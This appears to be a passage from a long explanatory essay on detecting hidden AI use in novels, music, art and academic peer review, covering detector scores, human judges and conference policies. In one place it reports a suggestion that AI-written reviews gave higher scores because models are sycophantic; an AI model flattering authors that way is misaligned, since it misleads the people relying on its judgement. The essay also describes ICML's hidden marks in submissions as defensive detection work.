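The public played no part in raising the first doubts about Jerry Falade and Kathryn O'Connor Mertens. Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, wrote the crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. In July 2026 Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, won it in an auction among 14 publishers. Reported values for the two-book deal ranged from $2 million to $4 million.

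While other sales were still going on, an editor raised questions about AI. Falade's agents at Europa Content went back to him and then withdrew the manuscript on 29 July. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* quotes the agents as saying they were "no longer able to authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved", but they didn't say that AI had written it.

The two sides disagree about nearly everything that happened in between. The agents say they had vetted the book with Falade and that parts of his account later changed. Falade says nobody asked him about AI. He told *The Bookseller*, a trade magazine, that he was concerned someone had run his book through faulty detection software. KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* reports that his agent, Marc Gerald, denied this. Falade admits he used AI for research but denies using it to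 write. He has hired a lawyer and says he still intends to publish the novel.

SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) lists the evidence Falade said he had: time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book's development. The essay argues that the manuscript "did not fail a test" and that its author could not prove where it came from.

Plagiarism Today saw significance in the agents' decision to pull the book themselves, because they gave up a commission of at least $300,000. Their decision is good evidence that they had serious doubts, but weaker evidence that the doubts were correct, since selling a book they couldn't vouch for might have made publishers warier of their next one. An editor may have noticed AI use that Falade's agents and many rival bidders had missed, or an honest writer may have lost the deal because a conversation went badly. Without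 Falade's answers, outsiders have little evidence for deciding which happened.

Much more is public about Mertens, because Kathleen Schmidt reprinted a newsletter report containing the full letter that Mertens's agent sent to colleagues. In November 2026 the agent, Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates, was selling Mertens's first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, in several countries. O'Keefe had asked Mertens at the start whether she used AI, and Mertens had said no. The agency's contract forbade using AI for anything except background research. O'Keefe had also run parts of the text through two AI checkers, from Grammarly and Winston, and both classed it as human.

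At nine one morning, a British publisher told O'Keefe that a third checker, Pangram Pro, had found signs of AI generation in the text. Mertens had given O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. She said she had used Grammarly's punctuation, grammar and formatting tools, but denied using a language model to write her prose. By the time O'Keefe wrote the letter later that day, the agency had dropped Mertens and begun to cancel every deal for the book. These reportedly included a two-book agreement in Germany, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026).

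Schmidt asked why Pangram had flagged a text that two other detectors had passed. One possible answer is that the other two miss a lot of AI writing, so a pass from them is weak evidence that a human wrote the text. Suppose one submission in ten is AI-written, and Pangram catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags one human text in a thousand. Suppose also that the other two detectors each miss half of all AI texts but pass every human one. If the three detectors' errors are independent, a text with the same results as Mertens's has about a 96% chance of being AI-written. If Pangram's false positive rate for this kind of prose is 1%, the chance falls to about 71%.

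Both figures should be lower, because they don't account for the drafts. They also treat every text as wholly human or wholly AI. Pangram often flags human writing that a model has lightly edited, so if Grammarly had reworded some of Mertens's sentences, the flag and her denial could both be accurate. O'Keefe wrote that Pangram's results contradicted Mertens's account, but that is true only if nothing she admits to using could have triggered the flag.

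Mertens has since denied the allegations in a statement. She says her drafts, handwritten notes and research show she wrote the novel herself, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. She is taking legal advice.

### Claims of racial bias

Falade, who is Black, says the scrutiny of his book was due at least partly to his race. Orélien said the campaign against him was racially motivated and meant to silence him, and later described weeks of threats and racist harassment. Such harassment would be wrong whether or not the accusation was true, and it doesn't show whether an author used AI.

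Bias could also affect which books people check. A detector has no information about an author's race, but a person chooses which texts to run through it. RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026) reports that by 6 October someone had run all eight novels on the Goncourt's second list through Pangram. Checking every candidate is fairer than checking one, but Orélien had already lost his place by then. To judge his complaint, we would need to know which other books his accusers had tested before they posted, and what they found.

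Another possibility is that some writing resembles AI output even when no AI was used. Writing about Nazir's story, the critic Lina Abushouk argued that prize culture has long rewarded a set formula for "authentic" postcolonial prose, heavy with landscape, poverty and endurance. Models have learned that formula from published fiction and can reproduce it convincingly. Abushouk was mainly criticising the judges' taste, but her argument also implies that a Caribbean writer's prose in this tradition may look more machine-generated than the prose of a writer from elsewhere. O'Sullivan expected the writers harmed by detectors to be those whose style happens to overlap with generated prose. Nobody has shown that this happened to Nazir or Orélien, and five cases are too few to show whether race affects who loses a contract.

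### How much proof the deciders wanted

| Writer | Who raised the doubt | Main evidence | Who decided | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballard | Readers online | Style, a detector score, a newspaper's evidence | Hachette | Commitment to original work |
| Nazir | Readers online | Style and detector results, then his drafts | Commonwealth Foundation | Trust in the author's declaration, then a review of drafts |
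| Orélien | Anonymous X account | Detector results and outside opinions | Académie Goncourt | AI "in all likelihood" |
| Orélien | Same account | File metadata | Boréal | AI use that he had denied |
| Falade | An editor | Answers the agent found inconsistent | Europa Content | Could not authenticate the book's history |
| Mertens | A British publisher | One detector result | Her agent | A "significant question-mark" |

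Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and the Goncourt's "in all likelihood" sounds at least as strict. The agents set a much lower bar, since a doubt the author couldn't remove was enough, even if they didn't believe AI had written the book. This puts the burden of proof on writers, whose evidence is always open to suspicion. Drafts helped to clear Nazir, but Mertens's eleven drafts didn't save any deals.

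A lower standard can be reasonable. No author is entitled to a prize, and an agent can decline a client for almost any reason. Publishers also worry about copyright, because American law doesn't protect machine-made text without enough human expression in it. According to KERA's report, prompts alone don't meet that requirement. A publisher could therefore pay millions for a book that others were free to copy.

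Financial incentives can lower the standard of proof further. Suppose a publisher expects to lose nine times as much by releasing an AI-written book as by dropping a human-written one. If it considers only its own losses and not the author's, it should drop any book with more than a 10% chance of being AI-written, even though nine in ten authors at that threshold would be innocent.

The same reasoning may help to explain why Simon & Schuster kept *Daggermouth*, a dystopian romance by H.M. Wolfe. According to an August *Wall Street Journal* report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, *The Atlantic* found hallmarks of AI in the book and cited a paper by Tuhin Chakrabarty, who had run the novel through Pangram. Wolfe denies using AI, and the publisher said that nobody should draw conclusions about an author's work from tools that produce false positives. Chakrabarty suggested that the publisher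 kept the book because it was already a bestseller. Dropping it would have been expensive, but a publisher could also sincerely believe that a detector result is not enough evidence. O'Keefe had similar evidence about an unpublished first novel and made the opposite decision within a day.

Few publishers have written down what they would accept as proof. Penguin Random House told Publishers Weekly that its contracts require "original" work and that it trains editors to discuss AI with authors. An executive at one of the five largest publishers told the *Journal* that the firm had decided against adding specific AI terms to its contracts because the technology was changing so fast. Some agents avoid asking authors about AI, some refuse anyone who has used it even for research, and others run manuscripts through detectors.

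None of the five writers seems to have had a formal appeal to anyone independent of the decision-makers. The foundation's review of Nazir's drafts came closest, but the foundation was reviewing its own prize. Ballard, Falade and Mertens have all turned to lawyers or spoken of legal action, which is slow and may come too late to save a sale.

Some people in the trade want a common procedure. Kelly Farber, a literary scout, argues in *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection* that agents should act collectively as "witch hunts" multiply. Jarrel de Matas, an academic interviewed by Global Voices, noticed while judging medical residents that some could not present their case reports as well as they had apparently written them. The Global Voices article compares this to a thesis hearing, in which candidates defend their work in person. A novelist could likewise explain to an independent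 editor why a chapter changed between drafts. Such a hearing would be fallible, because someone who had studied a machine's draft closely might pass and a nervous or ill author might do badly, but it would at least let the accused answer before losing their deals.

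## Fans of music, art and games

Fans can often check more than the finished work. A band normally has members, earlier recordings and concerts, and an illustrator has sketches and working files. If these are missing, fans have a reason to suspect AI use regardless of how the work looks or sounds. An artist who has them can show them to answer an accusation.

### The Velvet Sundown

In June 2025 a psychedelic rock band called the Velvet Sundown released two albums on Spotify. Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown* says Reddit users became suspicious because the songs kept appearing in their personalised playlists, yet they could find little about the band online. *AI-generated rock band covertly gains 500,000 Spotify listeners* reports that other people found no record of the four named members and noticed signs of AI in the band's pictures and lyrics. Finding no record of four band members is better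 evidence than finding no record of an author, because musicians who play together usually leave some trace, such as a concert listing.

In late June a man calling himself Andrew Frelon used a fake X account to pose as the band's spokesman. GBH (2025) reports that he talked to *Rolling Stone* and other outlets about the band's use of AI, then admitted he had lied about being involved. Deezer, a rival streaming service, separately flagged the music as entirely AI-generated. The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown’s AI saga is 2025’s weirdest music story* (2025) reports that the real makers confirmed it on their official accounts on 5 July, though Berklee gives the date as 3 July. They called the band a "synthetic music project guided by human creative direction".

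Frelon's admission was very weak evidence, even though the music did turn out to be synthetic, because he had nothing to lose by making it and got a lot of attention for it. The makers' own statement is much better evidence, but they didn't explain in it how much of the composing people did.

### Wizards of the Coast and *Crimson Desert*

Wizards of the Coast publishes *Magic: The Gathering*, a card game known for its fantasy illustrations. On 4 January 2024 it posted an advertisement showing cards from the game in a Victorian-style laboratory. Kotaku Australia reports that fans noticed odd details, including the writing on a pressure gauge. The company denied using AI and suggested that fans were confused because the style differed from the card art.

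On 7 January, Wizards of the Coast reversed its position and said that AI components from tools such as Photoshop seemed to have got into the image. Techdirt's *WotC Denies Using AI Generative Art In Promo Materials* (2024) adds that an outside supplier had provided the background. The fans were right about that background, although Vice notes that humans made the art on the cards. The denial may have been an honest mistake if the supplier hadn't mentioned using AI.

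Players of *Crimson Desert*, an action game by the studio Pearl Abyss, got an answer faster. Within days of its release in March 2026, they had posted pictures of suspicious paintings inside the game's buildings. Kotaku (2026) describes smudged faces and "horse people". One player quoted in Aftermath's *Crimson Desert Caught Using AI Images, Resulting Apology Written For Suckers* asked, "That's AI or am I crazy?" Another said which staircase in which manor had the painting, so anyone with the game could check.

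On 22 March the studio confirmed that it had used AI tools for some two-dimensional props early in development. It apologised and promised an audit, and *That is Egregious* (Carcasole, 2026) reports that it added a disclosure to the game's Steam page. *Crimson Desert developer apologizes for ‘accidental’ inclusion of AI art* (Video Games Chronicle, 2026) quotes the studio's claim that it had meant to replace the images and left them in unintentionally. The studio's statement is good evidence that the players were right, but weaker evidence that the images were left in by accident, because that claim made the studio look better.

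A company can easily confirm that fans were right by admitting it used AI, but showing that they were wrong is much harder, because a company that did use AI can also deny it, as Wizards did. Lists of settled cases will therefore undercount fans' mistakes.

### The ban on Ben Moran

In December 2022, moderators of r/Art, a Reddit forum with about 22 million members, made one of the best-known false accusations of AI use. They removed *A Muse in Warzone*, an illustration by Ben Moran, a digital artist based in Vietnam, and banned Moran for breaking a rule against AI art.

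Moran offered to send the moderators the layered Photoshop file. According to Hyperallergic's *Artist Banned From Subreddit Over Work Resembling AI Art*, one moderator answered, "I don’t believe you", and added that the design was so obviously AI-prompted that it wouldn't matter if Moran had painted it. This turned a rule against using AI into a rule against looking like AI, and no file could have proved that Moran had followed the second rule.

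Artnet News reports that the picture took about a month. According to PC Gamer's *Artist banned from art subreddit because their work looked AI-generated*, a colleague at Moran's studio had started it as a possible cover for a fantasy novel. So many people protested that r/Art closed to the public for several hours, and one protest picture received 125,000 upvotes.

Upvotes are no better evidence of who painted something than a moderator's impression. No independent examiner seems to have ruled on the case, but Moran's account is convincing. Someone who had faked the picture would have taken a big risk by offering the working file, and the colleague and client involved in the commission could have contradicted a false story.

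### What files, recordings and concerts can prove

A layered file keeps parts of a picture, such as the sketch, colours and highlights, separate. Image generators usually produce a single flat picture, so r/Art's moderators could have learned a lot by opening Moran's file. The file wouldn't have been conclusive, because a person can paint over an AI image and end up with a file full of genuine brushwork. Software such as Qwen-Image-Layered, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in December 2025, can also split a flat picture into layers automatically. Abandoned sketches and changes that match dated messages from a client would be harder to fake.

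The closest equivalent in music is a set of stems, the separate recordings of the voice, drums and other parts, but AI can generate these too. *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) mixed AI stems with real ones and found that traces of AI survived in the finished song, but an ordinary detector couldn't distinguish these mixtures from songs that were entirely AI-generated. The detector could therefore give the same result for a musician who sang over an AI backing track as for someone who typed a prompt.

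A recording of the work in progress shows the order in which an artist made the marks. Short, sped-up videos are no longer strong evidence, because Paints-Undo, a free program from 2024, can generate a video from a finished picture showing how someone might have drawn it. A long, continuous broadcast in which the artist responds to viewers' requests would probably be much harder to fake.

Live performance is the hardest of the three for software to imitate, but a concert shows only that the band exists and can play its songs, which a model could still have generated. The Velvet Sundown's makers, for example, could have hired four musicians to learn the albums. A lack of concerts is also weak evidence of AI use on its own, since many people who record music never perform it.

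### Accusations on art forums

Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*, studied how often suspicions like those in Moran's case arise on Reddit. Of the 140 art forums on their list, they obtained data for 57, up to the end of 2023. They used a language model to find comments implying that a posted image was AI-made. The model classified 84% of a hand-checked sample of comments correctly.

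The model found 7,322 such comments on 4,375 posts. In 87% of those posts, the person who posted the image hadn't already said it was AI. Accusations were still rare. Only 0.49% of image posts in 2022 and 2023 involved an accusation or the poster's own admission of using AI.

Admissions peaked in August 2022 and then declined, while accusations stayed high for longer and became more hostile. In forums with no rule about AI, the share of accusing comments with a negative tone rose from 28% in early 2023 to 51% at the end of the year. In forums that banned AI, the share rose only from 39% to 42%.

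Matatov and colleagues didn't check whether the accusations were correct, but they found that accused posts tended to have more upvotes and comments. Even if false accusations are rare, successful human artists may face more of them simply because they have larger audiences. Suppose each viewer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly accusing a picture, independently of other viewers. A picture that 100 people see then has a 1% chance of drawing a false accusation, while one that 20,000 people see has an 86% chance.

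### Whether artists are better judges

Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024), in *Organic or Diffused*, compared artists with people recruited from a crowdworking site. They collected 280 works by 53 artists in seven styles and used five image generators to produce 350 images in the same styles. Each participant judged 20 images, and the researchers left "not sure" answers out of the scores.

| Judges | True positive rate | False positive rate |
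|---|---|---|
| 177 crowdworkers | 59.3% | 40.8% |
| 3,803 professional artists | 74.6% | 23.5% |
| 13 expert artists | 85.4% | 20.8% |

The experts were professional artists who the researchers knew had experience spotting AI images. They caught more AI images than other professionals did, but mistook human art for AI almost as often as the others. The comparison for human art is rough because the experts made only about 80 judgements of it.

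Some of the experts' evidence depended on knowing how artists work. In one AI "watercolour", they noticed white painted over dark, which is impossible with transparent paint. But the same attention to detail led them to mistake human errors for signs of AI. In a painting of a moonlit bedroom, they took the slightly misplaced shadow of a window latch as evidence of AI, but the artist had apparently been careless.

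The more accurate groups were also more confident, so craft knowledge seems to have improved both accuracy and confidence. Hive, a commercial detector, did better than any of the groups, with no false positives and a miss rate of 3.2%. But it missed 20.6% of AI images altered with Glaze, a tool artists use to stop models copying their style, compared with 9.0% for the experts.

Later tests found a smaller advantage for artists. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a late-2024 test in which 11,123 blog readers judged 50 pictures. People who described art as their job or greatest passion were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 59.0% for those who knew almost nothing about art.

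*Judging AI-generated paintings* (Huang, Shen and Gan, 2026) found no clear benefit from professional training. In March 2025, 356 people saw six historical paintings, each beside an AI version, and had to pick the AI one. People with professional art training were right 52.6% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance, while those with some art education were right 58.4% of the time. Two-thirds of all participants mistook Grant Wood's *American Gothic* for the AI picture, perhaps because its smooth surfaces and stiff figures look artificial.

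Better image generators may have reduced the artists' advantage, but these tests can't show that. The organisers of both tests had removed AI images with obvious defects, and such defects are among the things trained artists notice best. Huang and colleagues also had only 57 professionals and six pairs of paintings. Craft knowledge seems to improve accuracy, but how much depends heavily on the images.

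People seem to be misled by what they like, even if they consider themselves art experts or dislike AI art. In Chen and colleagues' study, participants thought their favourite picture was human-made 76.6% of the time, while other participants thought so about the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The gap was about as large when the favourite was AI-made, and self-described art experts showed as large a gap as everyone else. Among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 80% of those whose favourite was AI-made believed a human had made it.

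People named their favourites after judging all the pictures, so some may have chosen from those they already thought were made by humans. But if liking a work does make people less suspicious, an artist's most devoted fans could be slow to notice AI use, even though they know the artist's earlier work best.

### Whether listeners can tell

Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of people couldn't tell AI music from human music. The polling company Ipsos had asked 9,000 people in eight countries to judge three songs, two of them AI-generated. But *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* points out that anyone who got even one song wrong counted as a failure. Only 3% passed, whereas 12.5% would be expected to pass by guessing at random. Many listeners probably made the same mistake, such as taking the AI songs for human ones, but Deezer didn't publish results for each song.

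Deezer also has an interest in showing that people need help spotting AI music. It runs its own detector and has applied for two patents on the technology. SoundGuys reports that the music magazine Billboard uses Deezer's labels to identify AI songs in its charts.

In a more informative experiment, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (*Echoes of Humanity*, 2025) paired songs that people had made using Suno, a music generator, with human songs from a collection that predates it. When the 308 participants picked one song as AI, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than chance. They were right 66% of the time for pairs that sounded similar, and 75% for similar pairs with lyrics. These percentages exclude the 43% of answers in which people said "both", "neither" or that they couldn't tell.

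Close comparison therefore seems to help. Fans may have an advantage when they can play a suspicious song beside the same artist's older recordings, although the experiment didn't test this.

Practical experience helped too. With other factors held equal, the odds of being right were about 3.5 times as high for people who had played an instrument for more than ten years as for those who had played for less than a year. Knowing about AI music services multiplied the odds by about 2.4. Formal musical education had no clear benefit.

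Listeners can also be consistently wrong about a particular piece. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 80.4% of listeners who hadn't been told the origin of a calm human composition thought it was AI, and 76.5% thought its AI counterpart was human. Listeners seemed to treat small flaws as a sign of human music, whereas Ha's expert artists treated them as a sign of AI.

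How likely an accusation is to be right also depends on where the listener found the song. Deezer reported in July 2026 that AI tracks made up more than half of its new uploads, according to BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere*. But in November 2025, when AI tracks were already about a third of uploads, they accounted for only about 0.5% of streams. A listener who caught 80% of AI songs and wrongly accused 10% of human ones would be right in 89% of accusations if half the songs they heard were AI, but in only about 4% if 0.5% were.

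## Peer reviewers and other professional evaluators

Researchers and admissions officers also look for hidden AI use. Unlike novel readers or fans, they know the subject well and usually work from confidential documents. They often have a written rule on what use of AI is allowed, and somebody has the power to investigate and punish a breach.

In peer review, researchers assess one another's papers before publication, so authors and reviewers can each suspect the other of using AI. The best-documented cases come from AI conferences, where an accepted paper counts for about as much as a journal article and many authors have to review others' submissions in return.

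### Suspicious reviews at ICLR 2026

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) posts its submissions and their reviews publicly online. Reviewers for its 2026 meeting were allowed to use a large language model (LLM) if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, but having one write the whole review could break the conference's code of ethics.

In November 2025, authors began to complain publicly about the reviews they had received. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes complaints that reviewers had passed on a model's false statements as feedback. *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025) quotes Graham Neubig, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who had received reviews that were "very verbose with lots of bullet points" and included requests for analyses that reviewers in the field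 don't normally request. The bullet points are a style cue that anyone could have noticed, but recognizing the requests as odd took expertise.

Neubig couldn't prove the suspicion, so he offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan all the submissions and reviews for AI text. Max Spero, the chief executive of the detection company Pangram, replied the next day. On 18 November, the company published *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), which classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and more than half of all reviews as involving some AI. As a check, Emi ran the same model on ICLR's 2022 reviews, and it labelled none as fully AI-generated.

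Pangram sells detectors and had a commercial interest in a striking result, but the check on older reviews is good evidence that its detector rarely labels purely human reviews as AI-written. The check is much weaker evidence about reviews that a person and a language model wrote together, since there were hardly any in 2022.

The scan also allows a rough test of submitting authors' suspicions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined 58 ICLR reviews that had drawn accusations of AI use. Pangram classified 86.2% of them as fully AI-generated and 3.4% as fully human. If people had accused reviews at random, only about 21% would have been classified as fully AI-generated, so the accusers seem to have been good at recognising AI reviews.

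However, Pangram's labels can be wrong, and some accusers may have used a detector before complaining. People are also most likely to complain about blatant cases. We can learn little from the 58 reviews about how many AI reviews authors missed, because an author who suspected a review may have said nothing.

Someone who can read thousands of reviews is more likely to notice repeated wording than an author who sees only a few, because a stock question can look reasonable the first time. Baumann and colleagues had AI models review 60 ICLR papers and found that the models often reused phrases. Claude wrote "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in the real ICLR reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers.

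### How the organisers responded

Soon after the complaints, ICLR announced that it would use detectors to decide which papers and reviews to examine more closely. It wouldn't reject a paper for AI use unless an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviewing of several papers, found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. Authors who had received a bad review were to send their evidence to the chairs in a confidential message. This was a better option than posting on social media, because the chairs could check the evidence and knew who the reviewer was.

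In its later retrospective, ICLR explains that it ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had classed as entirely AI-written. The chairs weighed this when judging a review's quality, much as they would if it were suspiciously short. The organisers didn't want to punish reviewers whose judgements were sound but who had used a model to help with the writing. They said they would remove reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews, but the retrospective doesn't give a number.

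Anonymity normally protects an accused reviewer from public attack. During the same review period, however, somebody exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of many authors and reviewers. The organisers then received reports of threats and harassment, and some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores.

### Marked submissions at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had a better way to prove that a reviewer had broken its rules on LLM use. For its 2026 meeting, it assigned each reviewer one of two policies. The conservative policy banned LLMs except for incidental use in tools such as spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use LLMs to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper. Reviewers who had insisted on the permissive policy did not have to follow the conservative one.

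*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers used invisible marks in submissions to detect LLM use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. A model given a marked file would usually leave a recognisable trace in its review. In tests beforehand, most models did so more than 80% of the time. A person checked every case, partly to rule out reviewers who had noticed the mark and mentioned it.

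ICML deleted the 795 reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. The papers belonged to 398 of the offending reviewers, who had to review in order to submit their own work. The rejections also affected their co-authors, who may not have known about the reviews. Another 108 offenders had no submission tied to their reviewing. The organisers removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of each person's reviews had broken the rule.

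The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one of all the reviews written under the ban at 0.0001. This makes the marks far stronger evidence than a detector score, because they don't depend on how the reviewer writes. Some reviewers also contacted the organisers to admit the breach. But a mark shows only that somebody gave the paper to an LLM and used its output. Agarwal and colleagues said they weren't judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

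The marks missed most of the hidden AI use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of ICML's reviewers, conducted after the conference made its decisions. Of the respondents who had worked under the ban, 22.5% admitted using an LLM, even though the survey excluded everyone who had been caught. The marks flagged only about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban.

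These two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts people and the other reviews. A reviewer might also have asked a model to explain one equation without copying anything from its answer. The permissive group gives a better idea of how much the marks missed. In that group, 91.5% of respondents said they had used an LLM, but the same test flagged only about 2.9% of reviews. The organisers had expected to catch mainly people who pasted a model's output straight into the form, and news of the marks had spread early in the review period.

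Kim and colleagues also ran samples of the reviews through Pangram. It classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written among reviewers whom ICML had randomly assigned to the ban, compared with 35.4% among those assigned to the permissive policy. The ban seems to have reduced AI use without coming close to ending it. The remaining 51.8% under the ban is much higher than the 22.5% who admitted using an LLM, perhaps because people who broke the rule were less willing to answer the survey or to answer it honestly. Pangram may also have labeled some reviews "mixed" because the reviewers used permitted tools.

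An author could hardly have guessed from a score which policy a reviewer was under. Papers that ICML randomly moved to the AI ban averaged 3.31 out of 6, and those that stayed under the permissive policy averaged 3.32. Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and suggested that this was because models are sycophantic. The ICML result doesn't rule out this explanation, because the permissive policy still told reviewers to make their own judgements. But lenient or hurried reviewers may also be more likely to use AI, which could explain Emi's finding.

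### Polished and translated reviews

A common objection to these checks is that a review can read like AI and still contain a human's judgement. A reviewer who is less confident in English might read the paper, decide what is wrong with it and write the review, then use a model only to improve or translate the text.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* tested how often detectors misclassify human reviews polished by an LLM. The researchers took reviews written before 2018 and had several models correct the grammar and improve the flow without changing the content. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-generated, and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. Pangram's rate was 0.5% for reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% for those polished by Qwen. Translating human reviews with an LLM caused similar errors, but light edits in the style of Grammarly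 did not.

The researchers think Pangram's 21% estimate for ICLR may therefore be too high, though polishing alone can't explain the figure. If people had written all 75,800 reviews and a model had then carefully polished them, Pangram would have labelled about 2,350 as AI-generated, far fewer than the 15,899 it did label. But the researchers also tested reviews in which a model expanded a person's main points into full prose, and Pangram labelled more than 90% of these as AI. Some of the 15,899 could easily be reviews of this kind, where the reviewer reached the verdict and the model wrote nearly all the words.

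Reviewers can also easily let a model do more than polish their reviews. When the researchers attached the paper or forgot to say that the content must stay the same, models sometimes added points the reviewer had never made. Reviewers who didn't read the result carefully could submit a criticism the model had invented while believing that the model had only fixed their grammar.

One possible solution is to compare the claims in reviews rather than their wording. *Sem-Detect* (2026) found that AI-generated reviews of the same paper share more claims than human reviews do, even when a model has refined the human reviews. A detector that uses both claims and wording misclassified fewer than 3.5% of refined reviews. This is not clearly better than Pangram's 3.1%, although the two tests used different reviews.

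ICML replied to the objection that its reviewers had promised not to use LLMs, so using one to polish a review was still a breach. It had allowed polishing under its other policy because of two small surveys. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 70% of respondents were likely to use a model for polishing, and about 40% said that losing help with writing would hamper them or might make them stop reviewing. The organisers acknowledged that once they allowed polishing, they could no longer use some detectors to catch reviewers who went further.

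ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* now requires anyone who uses a model to write or edit a review to also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. Paper authors don't see this material, but senior organisers can compare it with the final review and treat a substantial mismatch as misrepresentation. This is a fairer test than a detector score because it concerns where the judgement came from. The policy forbids reviewers from having a model write the "original" assessment too, but this would be hard to prove.

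Other conferences have used AI reviews openly. AAAI-26, another large AI conference, added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) found that AI reviews beat even unusually good human ones on every measure tested. If so, an author who unknowingly receives an AI review may get better feedback than expected, but would still be misled about whose opinion it was. Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers tend to agree with one another, so several AI reviews add less than several human ones would.

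### Leftover notes and invented references in papers

Readers who suspect a paper often start with traces anyone can check. Volunteers search published papers for phrases that belong in a chatbot's reply and check whether the cited works exist. They also look for odd wording, such as a strange synonym for a standard technical term, though this is weaker evidence because paraphrasing software produced it before ChatGPT. They post what they find in public lists or on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published research. A comment there can alert a journal, but only the journal can correct or retract the paper.

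*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026), published in October 2026, lists blatant examples of these traces in 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and more than a dozen papers on arXiv, a public archive where researchers post work without peer review. Shah, who had been ICML 2026's scientific integrity chair, used software to find candidates, then checked them by hand and left out many ambiguous ones.

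Many of the papers contain notes that their results are placeholders. According to a note in one submission, its values "should be replaced by actual experimental outputs". An arXiv paper gives success rates of 100% and 90.6% in its abstract, but the caption of the table they come from describes them as part of a "planning scenario". Other submissions have "TBD" (to be determined) in place of a finding, in one case in the abstract.

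These notes are strong evidence that the authors submitted an unfinished paper or one with made-up results. They are weaker evidence of AI use, because people also put dummy numbers in drafts. Shah says the notes don't establish whether AI was involved, whether anyone ran the experiments or whether anyone meant to deceive. At least two of the arXiv papers had been online since December 2025, ten months before the list appeared, without their notes attracting wide attention.

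Expert reviewers can also miss serious problems. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an error planted in a paper. Reviewers have little time, and few are likely to look up every reference.

ICLR therefore automated the first step for its 2026 papers. Its software extracted the references and looked for each one in bibliographic databases and on the web, but it made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs checked the flagged references, and then the programme chairs checked them again, so at least three people examined each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference but let the authors appeal. That year it rejected 779 papers without full review, for invented references and other violations.

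The procedure works well because the final decision depends on whether a cited paper exists, not on anyone's ability to recognise AI prose. Authors can defend themselves by producing the paper. The organisers also didn't need to prove that a model had invented the reference, since ICLR holds authors responsible for false references wherever they came from.

### Detector scores as grounds for rejection

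The NeurIPS conference relied much more heavily on a detector in 2026. Its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required authors to write the text themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 of these papers, 18.4% of the total, and said it would reject another 123 unless their authors showed that they had followed the rule.

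Pangram normally scores passages of about 250 to 350 words, and it flagged every passage in 28.2% of the submissions. The organisers worried that a little AI text could cause Pangram to flag a long passage, so they reran the test with passages of about 100 words. They then rejected papers on three grounds:

- 77 papers had at least 90% of their passages flagged.
- 79 had at least 80% flagged, and an author had another rejected paper or had submitted several papers alone.
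- 22 had at least 50% flagged, and the authors had denied using AI or hadn't declared it.

None of these authors could normally appeal. The 123 others had 80–90% of their passages flagged, but there was no further evidence against them. They could submit a version history showing that the ideas predated the AI editing and that a person had checked the result.

The organisers had some good evidence for their thresholds. Pangram flagged fewer than half of the passages in each of 159 papers from a 2022 conference on a similar subject. They also applied various kinds of permitted editing to ten samples of human text, and Pangram flagged none of them. But ten samples are too few to be reassuring, because if Pangram wrongly flagged 3% of such passages, a test of ten would still produce no errors about 74% of the time.

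A 3% error rate for single passages needn't lead to many wrongful rejections, because most of a paper's many passages had to be flagged. The researchers who tested polished reviews make this point, but warn that it assumes the errors are independent. As with the twenty passages from Orélien's novel, errors within one author's work may not be independent. The second ground for rejection has the same weakness, since a flag on another paper by the same author may just repeat the first mistake.

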